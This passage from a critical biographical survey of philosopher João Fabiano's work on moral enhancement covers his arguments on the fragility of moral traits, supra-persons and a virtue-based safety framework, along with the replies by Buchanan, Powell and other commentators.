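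Stopping after one pill might not prevent the problem. Steve could become less outraged by world poverty and do less about it. He ought to reverse the change, but outrage would then seem to him too close to violence. By "irreversible" Fabiano means that people would be unwilling to go back, even if they could.

This is a slippery slope argument. Douglas had objected to such arguments that people who have taken the first step know more about its effects, so if they want to go further, that is some evidence that going further is good. Fabiano replied that this experience doesn't help if the first step has biased their judgement. He seems right, because someone on a drug that increases loyalty to a leader is a poor judge of whether to double the dose.

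The slope need not be endless, though. Suppose Steve's peacefulness is at 4 and he wants it to be at 5. At 5 he wants 5.5, and at 5.5 he wants 5.75. Each pill makes him want a little more, but he never passes 6. He keeps moving toward an extreme only if every increase raises his target by at least as much as it raises his peacefulness, and Fabiano gives no evidence that drugs would have that effect.

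His claim that traits are higher-order desires also fits Steve badly. Steve has aggressive impulses and wishes he did not, so his aggression and his desire about it already conflict. A pill that calmed the impulses without changing his opinion of violence would give him what he wanted and no new reason to take a second pill. Fabiano thought such a precise treatment was implausible and said that even if it existed, it would not count as deep moral enhancement. If it does not count, his argument does not cover some of the treatments people might most want.

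### A history full of accidents

The last argument for fragility is about how moral traits arose. Evolution builds on whatever is already there, and chance events such as migrations and mass deaths determine which variations survive. Human history then adds more accidents. Fabiano thinks a trait so easily shaped by past accidents will probably react unpredictably to new interference.

He illustrates this with a dog that steals a book and buries it. The book comes back chewed, stained and smelling of urine, and a full explanation of its condition would be long. If the dog had buried a wedding ring, a quick wash would restore it. Moral traits are more like the book, while the blood's capacity to carry oxygen is like the ring, in that it varies little between people and athletes can raise it with the drug EPO.

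Something with a complicated past is not always fragile. An old city's streets developed haphazardly over centuries, yet closing one seldom brings the city to a halt. Fabiano also cites the variety of human mating norms, from monogamy to polygamy, as a sign that moral traits have changed far more than bodies have. But societies have lived under all of these norms, which suggests that this part of morality can change a good deal without disaster.

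Allen Buchanan had already criticized the comparison of the human organism to a house of cards in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). Organisms often have several features that do the same job. They are also modular, so damage to one system need not spread to the rest. Small genetic changes often make no difference to the body because of what biologists call canalization. For example, changing the last letter in a three-letter unit of DNA usually leaves the resulting amino acid the same.

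Fabiano replied that these defences evolved against recurring threats, such as common mutations, and that evolution had not prepared people for drugs that alter their morals. More than 99.9 per cent of all species have died out despite such defences. He added that moral thinking draws on many brain systems at once, so modularity protects it less than it protects most other functions.

The reply shows that nobody can take robustness for granted, but his own paper contains some evidence for it. He notes that widely used antidepressants and drugs for attention deficit disorder already have modest effects on moral traits. No obvious social breakdown has followed. Moral traits may therefore tolerate small chemical changes fairly well, though this is little evidence of how they would respond to drugs powerful enough to do what advocates of moral enhancement want.

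### The dispute with Buchanan and Powell

The other 2020 paper also argues against Buchanan, who had examined Fabiano's thesis and is named as a referee on Fabiano's CV. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and the philosopher Russell Powell agree that human morality may be unfit for problems such as climate change, but they doubt that biomedical enhancement is the way to fix it.

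Fabiano (2020) reports in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?* that Buchanan and Powell begin their case with the point that an evolved trait need not be rigid. Evolution explains how human moral psychology arose, but how far it can change depends on what it is like now. History, they say, shows that it can change a great deal. People abolished slavery and fought fewer wars between groups, although evolution supposedly limits human sympathy to the group. Buchanan and Powell explain this by saying that concern for outsiders is advantageous when there is little violence, scarcity or disease. Because enhancement brings serious risks, they put the burden of proof on its advocates.

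Fabiano's answer depends on extreme risks, meaning risks of global catastrophe or human extinction. He lists climate change, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and argues that dealing with any of them takes co-operation on a scale humanity has never managed. For example, a larger world stock of grain would help people survive a volcanic or nuclear winter, but every country would rather others paid for it. Countries racing to build powerful AI may neglect safety unless they all agree to put it first. People who prevent a catastrophe can expect little credit, because nobody sees what they averted. A single rogue state might undo everyone else's efforts. With so much at stake and no sure solution, Fabiano considers it unreasonable to rely on traditional progress alone.

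He also questioned their examples. Abolition in the United States came only after a civil war that, by his figure, killed 3 per cent of the population. A technology that helped supporters of slavery to see slaves as their equals might have prevented that war. On war more generally, he cited work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller suggesting that countries have become more inclined to fight, and fight less only because they are further apart on average. He also cited a statistical analysis by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who concluded that the peace since 1945 does not show that violence has really declined, since wars may have become rarer but deadlier.

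The doubts about war are fair. The slavery example is less persuasive, because the people who most needed such a drug would have been the least willing to take it. The example is also hard to reconcile with the argument about Steve, where Fabiano wrote that people want to become better by their own conception of the good, not that of their enhanced successors. A committed slaveholder could have refused the drug on those grounds.

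His comparison with the Iraq War has a similar weakness. Fabiano notes that this attempt to spread democracy cost over a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people, and he finds it hard to imagine that reducing aggression in one rogue state with moral enhancement would be more expensive or deadly. But he is comparing the worst kind of traditional reform with a treatment that does not exist, and a hostile government would almost certainly fight foreigners who tried to drug its population.

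Fabiano also misreads Buchanan and Powell's claim that the present properties of moral psychology "screen off" its evolutionary history. In probability theory, this means that once the present properties are known, the history adds no further information. Fabiano takes it to mean filtering, as when doctors screen patients out of a trial, and objects that filtering can only reduce the number of possibilities. His immune system example is a better objection. A bodily defence might look useless until its history showed that it protects against a dormant disease. Since nobody has a complete account of present moral psychology, its history can still reveal dangers, much as in the heuristic he had used for his master's thesis.

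Persson and Savulescu had published their own reply, *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019). They accepted that hostility to outsiders varies with conditions but denied that this rules out a significant role for biomedical means. They also rejected the idea, which they attributed to Buchanan and Powell, that altruism is inescapably parochial. On that point, Fabiano's work on fragility puts him closer to his opponents than to his former supervisor.

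The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Buchanan and Powell did not object in principle to combining biomedical and cultural methods, but expected the biomedical ones to play no major part. Persson and Savulescu had already written, in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), that enhancement would be no "magic bullet" and would belong to a wider approach that included cultural and social measures. Fabiano's "why not both?" is therefore close to what the leading advocates already believed. Others doubted that enhancement would contribute much even as part of a wider approach. In *Climate Change, Cooperation, and Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), Handfield, Huang and Simpson surveyed research on the causes of human co-operation and found several likely obstacles to using moral enhancement against climate change.

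### Does fragility weaken the case for enhancement?

Fabiano concluded in the paper on fragility that any substantial technological change to moral traits is more likely to do harm than good. He argued against Buchanan and Powell that moral enhancement would probably be effective against known extinction risks, and that this is a strong reason to develop it. The two claims are compatible if developing enhancement means studying it and using it only once it is safe. But if the first claim is true, the second does not justify using enhancement soon.

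If the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10 per cent, a perfect treatment could lower it by at most 10 percentage points, but a bad one could raise it by much more. If harm is also more likely than benefit, giving the treatment to everyone can be expected to do more harm than good unless the harms are usually much smaller than the benefits. Fabiano's argument about irreversibility suggests that the harms might not be that much smaller.

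Fabiano sees some danger even in research. He argues that breaking something takes less knowledge than fixing it, so people will probably be able to alter moral traits before they know how to improve them. He also grants that the limits of moral education create a "safe boundary" that deep enhancement would probably cross. This supports Buchanan and Powell's position on the burden of proof. Traditional reform is slow and sometimes bloody, but it usually leaves people able to argue about the results and change course. Fabiano concedes that the safety and efficacy of enhancement are arguably a greater concern than those of traditional progress.

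Fabiano's arguments support studying how moral traits depend on one another, and how changing them in individuals affects groups, before anyone offers a treatment widely. In his thesis, he had argued that if people can avoid the pitfalls of moral enhancement, there is no substantial reason not to try to develop it. He hoped to use virtue theory to avoid those pitfalls.

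## Harvard, the 2021 papers and the record since

Fabiano published his proposal about virtue in 2021, while he was a visiting fellow at Harvard University's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics. The centre's *Annual Report 2020-2021* lists him as one of four visiting fellows for that academic year. Harvard was fully remote, so the centre ran its programme online, and Fabiano kept his postdoctoral fellowship in São Paulo. He also published an article in 2021 on beings with a higher moral status than humans. In it he thanks, among others, Stephen Campbell, another fellow at the centre that year.

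He then became a visiting fellow at the Ash Center in Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. He says on his PhilPeople profile that he worked there on democratic erosion, new technologies and the COVID-19 pandemic. The profile is undated, but he refers to the Safra fellowship as "last academic year", which places the Ash fellowship in 2021–22.

### Persons and supra-persons

In *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests* (2021), Fabiano reworked the third chapter of his thesis. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and he assumes that some beings' interests can matter more than others'. Most people think it is worse to kill a person than a dog, and they often explain this by the person's greater capacity for reasoning, including moral reasoning. If that explanation is right, a treatment that greatly increased this capacity might produce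 supra-persons, whose lives would count for more than ours.

Buchanan denied that this could happen. He thought of personhood as a threshold, like the voting age. Someone well past it does not get an extra vote. Douglas suggested a plateau instead. All typical adults would have the same status, but a being far enough above them could have more. Fabiano did not rule out supra-persons, and added that beings with such abilities, whatever their status, could threaten ordinary people.

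In the thesis, Fabiano discusses three scenarios, each less alarming than the one before. In the first, engineers create supra-persons from scratch. These beings grow up within a decade and live alongside ordinary people, whom they might deny resources or kill for the sake of a greater good. An optimist could reply that morally superior beings would do this only if it were right. Fabiano points out that humans have much greater moral capacities than other animals, yet harm them far more than less capable animals do, because humans also have more power.

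This comparison confuses ability with concern. People run factory farms because they are clever enough to build them and do not care enough about pigs, and moral enhancement would presumably aim to make people care more. An anonymous reviewer raised a related objection. Animals are not moral agents and so cannot act wrongly, the reviewer argued, whereas more moral agency might greatly reduce wrongful harm. Fabiano replied that such a reduction would be odd, since the arrival of moral agency had not reduced harm. But human power grew enormously over the same period, so it is hard to isolate the effect of moral agency. In the thesis, he granted that his point would not hold for an enhancement that improved moral capacities without adding power, but he thought such an enhancement unlikely because better co-operators would also become richer.

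He also argues that people would have reasons to resist even if supra-persons judged perfectly. He imagines an intelligent and entirely peaceful alien species that studies human history, concludes that the universe would be better without humans, and offers them a device that would painlessly end all human life. He expects most people would be at least reluctant to activate it. He argues that if people would have reasons to fight extinction by supra-persons, they already have reasons not to create supra-persons.

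In the second scenario, some existing people choose to become supra-persons. Douglas had argued that their gain in status would balance the relative loss to everyone else. Suppose John has the treatment and Jim does not. Fabiano replied that the loss falls on Jim, but the gain goes to "supra-John", who may have little in common with the John who wanted it. He relied on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea of a time-relative interest, which can be put roughly as

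strength of present interest = size of future benefit × degree of psychological connection

If Jim loses 10 and supra-John gains 10, but John's connection to supra-John is only 0.6, John's present interest in the gain is worth 6. Together, the two men are 4 worse off. McMahan compares a person who becomes vastly more intelligent and emotionally rich to a dog that becomes a person. The new life might be much better, but the dog would have little self-interested reason to want it.

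The size of this discount should depend on how quickly John changes. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Fabiano distinguishes connectedness, the weakest relation between any two stages of a life, from continuity, the weakest relation between neighbouring stages. Suppose John changes over ten years. Each year his relation to his self of the year before is 0.9, but by the end his relation to his original self is only 0.3. His connectedness is 0.3 and his continuity is 0.9. If he changed overnight, both would be 0.3. Fabiano writes in the article that continuity is what matters, since a man who lived for 969 years would still be the same man although he barely resembled his younger self. On that view, John loses very little if he is enhanced gradually. Fabiano accepts this, and says in the thesis that most of his objections do not apply to treatments that leave identity largely intact.

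The more basic problem is that a discount on John's present interest may not belong in the moral calculation. A foetus has almost no psychological connection to the adult it will become, so it would have only a tiny present interest in a drug that prevented chronic pain in adulthood. Giving it the drug would still be worth a great deal, because the adult would otherwise suffer for decades. Similarly, there will be a supra-John, and the gain is worth the full 10 to him.

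Fabiano replies that we do not normally consider the individual interests of people who do not exist, so supra-John's good life could give us only an impersonal reason to create him. But people who worry about climate change or nuclear waste do consider those who will exist later, and Fabiano's own case for moral enhancement appeals to humanity's long-term future. The discount is a good guide to whether John should want the treatment for his own sake, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the world would be better with supra-John in it.

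The third scenario harms no one directly. Everyone now alive willingly undergoes sterilisation, and the supra-persons develop so slowly that they reach their higher status only after all those people have died. Fabiano thought something would still be lost. John's wish to live in a more co-operative society comes fully true only if John lives in it, and Fabiano argued that humanity's wish for such a future likewise comes fully true only if the people who enjoy it are enough like us to count as our successors.

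He drew on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks people have several reasons to care about future generations. They love humanity, and many of their own activities would seem pointless if humanity were about to end. They want friendship, music and science to continue, and they stand in a kind of reciprocal relation with those who will come later. Fabiano doubted that a race of efficient, co-operative beings with little else in common with us would satisfy these concerns.

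Bernard Williams had defended preferring human beings on the ground that "they are us", and Savulescu objected that a white supremacist could say the same about white people. Fabiano agreed with Savulescu that belonging to the human species has no moral importance in itself. He suggested caring instead about beings who are capable of human flourishing, or who can carry on what people value, even if biologists would put them in another species. He did not specify how similar they would have to be, which is a serious gap because ordinary generations also replace one another and change their values. A modern secular city might have dismayed a medieval monk, but few people now would consider that a reason to have prevented the change.

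The thesis includes another argument for continuity that Fabiano left out of the article. He imagines super-intelligent aliens who can fill a planet for ten thousand years with either a hundred separate generations, each infertile and unaware of the others, or one population that reproduces throughout. Well-being is the same either way. Fabiano thought the second option better, and concluded that if this intuition is correct, there are impersonal reasons to prefer a very gradual replacement, perhaps over many generations. His objection is therefore more to producing supra-persons quickly than to producing them at all.

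### A safety framework based on virtue

In his other 2021 article, *Virtue theory for moral enhancement*, Fabiano proposed a safety framework with five requirements for pursuing deep moral enhancement without such losses. The framework should be unlikely to recommend something catastrophic even if its moral theory is wrong, and it should fit what scientists know about moral psychology. It should also keep traits in balance, preserve people's identities and take account of practical effects, including those on society as a whole.

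He thought virtue theory could meet all five. By virtue theory he meant a description of the traits that tend to lead to good results or good conduct, whatever "good" turns out to mean, and not virtue ethics, which makes virtue the basis of morality. A utilitarian and a strict follower of moral rules could both use such a description.

His main example is a pill that makes a man more inclined to seek the greatest total benefit for everyone. On a simple utilitarian view, the man should take as much as he needs to become fully co-operative. Someone thinking about virtues would also ask how the pill affects the man's loyalty to his group, his willingness to punish cheats and his sense of justice.

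Some numbers make the danger clearer. Suppose the man has to choose between two plans for a pair of families. The first gives each family 5, and the second gives one family 11 and the other 1. He likes large totals and dislikes inequality, so he scores a plan as

score = *w* × total − *k* × gap

If *w* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, the equal plan scores 10 and the unequal one scores 12 − 5 = 7, so he chooses the equal plan. If a pill then triples *w* without changing *k*, the equal plan scores 30 and the unequal one scores 36 − 5 = 31, so he switches. He dislikes inequality as much as before, so a test of that trait alone would show no problem. To keep his original choice, the pill would also have to raise *k* above 0.6.

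He has not necessarily become worse. A utilitarian would say that he has improved, since the families now get 12 between them instead of 10. Fabiano allowed that a man who, on reflection, cared more about the total could reasonably give up some of his egalitarianism. Looking at several traits together therefore helps people notice the trade-off, but they still need some view of what is good to settle it, a need Fabiano admitted is unavoidable in difficult cases.

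Fabiano thought it was an advantage for a safety framework that virtue ethics gives no clear answer when virtues conflict, which critics often count as a flaw. He thought people without a clear answer would think further before taking a drug whose effects they might later be unwilling to reverse. He is right if waiting does little harm. But he also believed that humanity's failure to co-operate exposes it to extinction, and if so, waiting is dangerous too.

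His evidence from neuroscience is less convincing. He cited work by William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland to show that moral thinking involves brain regions for emotion, perception, memory and abstract reasoning, with no single centre for maximising utility or following rules. He thought this fitted virtue theory best, since virtue involves responding well to particular situations. But chess also takes perception, memory and emotional control, even though it has exact rules and one aim.

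Fabiano argued that enhancing virtue was likely to preserve a person's identity. He cited experiments in which people tended to attribute good behaviour to someone's "true self" and thought that becoming better changed a person less than becoming worse. These experiments show how people talk about identity, which may have little to do with how many of a person's memories and aims survive a treatment. He also cited a study by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who concluded that morality is the most central part of identity. If they are right, changing someone's morals could be especially disruptive. He cites the same study in the article on supra-persons, alongside Parker Crutchfield's *Moral Enhancement Can Kill*.

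Fabiano conceded that an enhancement can increase virtue without preserving identity. A drug that gave an extreme psychopath a working conscience might make him much more virtuous but also break many of his links with his past. Fabiano thought most people would still welcome it, and said his framework was meant to make people notice losses of identity, not to place identity above everything else.

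### Which model of character?

Such a framework needs a list of traits, and in his thesis Fabiano compared five psychological models that might supply one. The big five are broad personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, that psychologists identified from patterns in how people describe themselves. Character strengths come from similar methods but correspond to familiar virtues such as courage and justice. James Hughes had already proposed them as a guide to moral enhancement. Nancy Snow's account uses cognitive-affective processing systems (CAPS), clusters of beliefs, desires and feelings that become active in situations a person experiences as similar. The other two models are social value orientation (SVO), which Fabiano had used in his simulation, and Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

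He rated each model on each requirement, from −1 (unlikely to meet it) to 2 (meets it by design). He split the requirement about scientific fit into two, added one for how closely the traits correspond to virtues, and counted the four requirements most relevant to catastrophe twice.

| Requirement (weight) | Big five | Character strengths | CAPS | SVO | Moral development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
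| Corresponds to virtues (1) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robust to moral uncertainty (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Realistic traits (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Technology could change them (1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preserves identity (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Balance between traits (2) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Practical considerations (2) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | **1** | **4** | **5** | **13** | **9** |

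Fabiano called SVO "significantly superior". Much of its lead comes from the weights. If every row of his table counted equally, SVO would beat moral development by only 8 to 7. (His written discussion rates moral development a point lower on practical considerations than the table does, which would make it 8 to 6.) SVO also gets full marks for robustness because it makes no assumptions about right and wrong. This leaves little room for moral error, but it also means that nobody can use SVO alone to determine which orientation is a virtue. Fabiano acknowledged this and suggested judging orientations by their effects on society. He also noted that SVO leaves out emotions and, in its usual form, group membership, although other researchers had begun to add the latter.

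Its strength is that it puts different motives on a common scale. Researchers can then calculate how changing one motive affects the balance, as in the example of the two families, and simulate what happens when many people change at once. The big five offer nothing comparable. Fabiano thought Hughes's enthusiasm for niceness showed the danger of promoting one attractive trait without considering what comes with it.

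Fabiano is not always so careful when he tentatively applies his own framework. He suggested that treatments to increase individualism and trust might speed up modernisation in developing countries, because rich countries tend to have more of both. But this correlation doesn't show that individualism made them rich. He also wondered whether reversing a decline in sex hormones could help stagnant economies by encouraging people to invest and explore. In both cases he started with an economic goal and looked for a trait to alter, a habit his framework was supposed to correct.

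A third suggestion was to spread a treatment among members of the terrorist group ISIS to reduce their aggression towards outsiders. Fabiano argued that changing them without their consent would be less coercive than killing them. His argument is plausible where killing really is the alternative, but a government with such a treatment would be tempted to use it much more widely.

### Commentaries on the virtue article

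The virtue article attracted several short commentaries in the same journal, *AJOB Neuroscience*. Fabiano had warned that selfish people might exploit enhanced altruists, and wanted enhancement to preserve the disposition to punish free-riders. Jon Rueda, a researcher at FiloLab in Granada, responded with a commentary named after Ned Flanders, the relentlessly kind neighbour in *The Simpsons*. According to FiloLab's *Enhancing Virtue without Becoming Ned Flanders?* (2021), Rueda objected to the assumption that morally enhanced people would be easy to deceive. He also argued that controlling free-riders should depend on well-designed institutions, not on the moral traits of fellow citizens.

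Within a country, Rueda is largely right. A tax office enforces contributions better than angry neighbours do, and it causes less personal hostility. His answer is less helpful for the global problems that motivated Fabiano, because there is no world government to punish a state that refuses to cut its emissions. States would first have to agree to create one, which is itself a problem of co-operation.

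Critics also focused on identity, which Battisti and Bina (2021) discussed in *Identity, Virtue Theory, and the Death of Moral Enhancement*. Other commentators argued that enhancing virtues might fail to preserve identity and could even damage it, partly because people normally acquire virtues through long practice. They preferred methods in which the person takes an active part. A man who becomes patient overnight after an injection may find his own reactions strange, because he has not spent years learning why he values patience and making it part of his life.

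Fabiano had partly anticipated this in his thesis, in reply to the philosopher Fabrice Jotterand, who thought the psychology behind moral enhancement too crude to change moral reasoning or the content of people's values. Fabiano answered that enhancement need not rely on a single drug. Making someone braver might take antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and repeated exposure to moderately risky situations in which courage pays off, in the right order and amounts. The patient would still have to practise. This version is much easier to defend on grounds of identity, but it loses some of the speed that made a technological solution attractive.

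Later writers have proposed a similar division of labour. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* describes articles by Hanhui Xu, who draws on the Confucian philosopher Mencius, and Jennifer Lockhart, who draws on Aristotle. Both conclude that genetic engineering cannot create moral virtue directly, but that using it to make good habits easier to acquire may be permissible.

A further commentary objected to how Fabiano had set up the comparison, arguing that analysing enhancement in terms of traits already commits one to a virtue-theoretical framework. The objection has some merit. If the question is which traits to change and how they affect one another, a theory of good traits has an obvious advantage over a theory of good consequences or good rules. A utilitarian could still adopt all five requirements as sensible precautions, and Fabiano himself said that utilitarians had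 practical reasons to do so. The list of requirements may therefore be more useful than the claim that only virtue theory can meet them.

Fabiano's PhilPeople publication list contains no reply to the commentaries and nothing dated after 2021. The article on supra-persons appeared in a journal issue in 2024, but it had been online since 2021.

### Last documented post

The latest dated record of a position held by Fabiano is his FAPESP profile, *João Lourenço de Araujo Fabiano*, which has figures from 14 May 2022. It lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of São Paulo with one ongoing scholarship.
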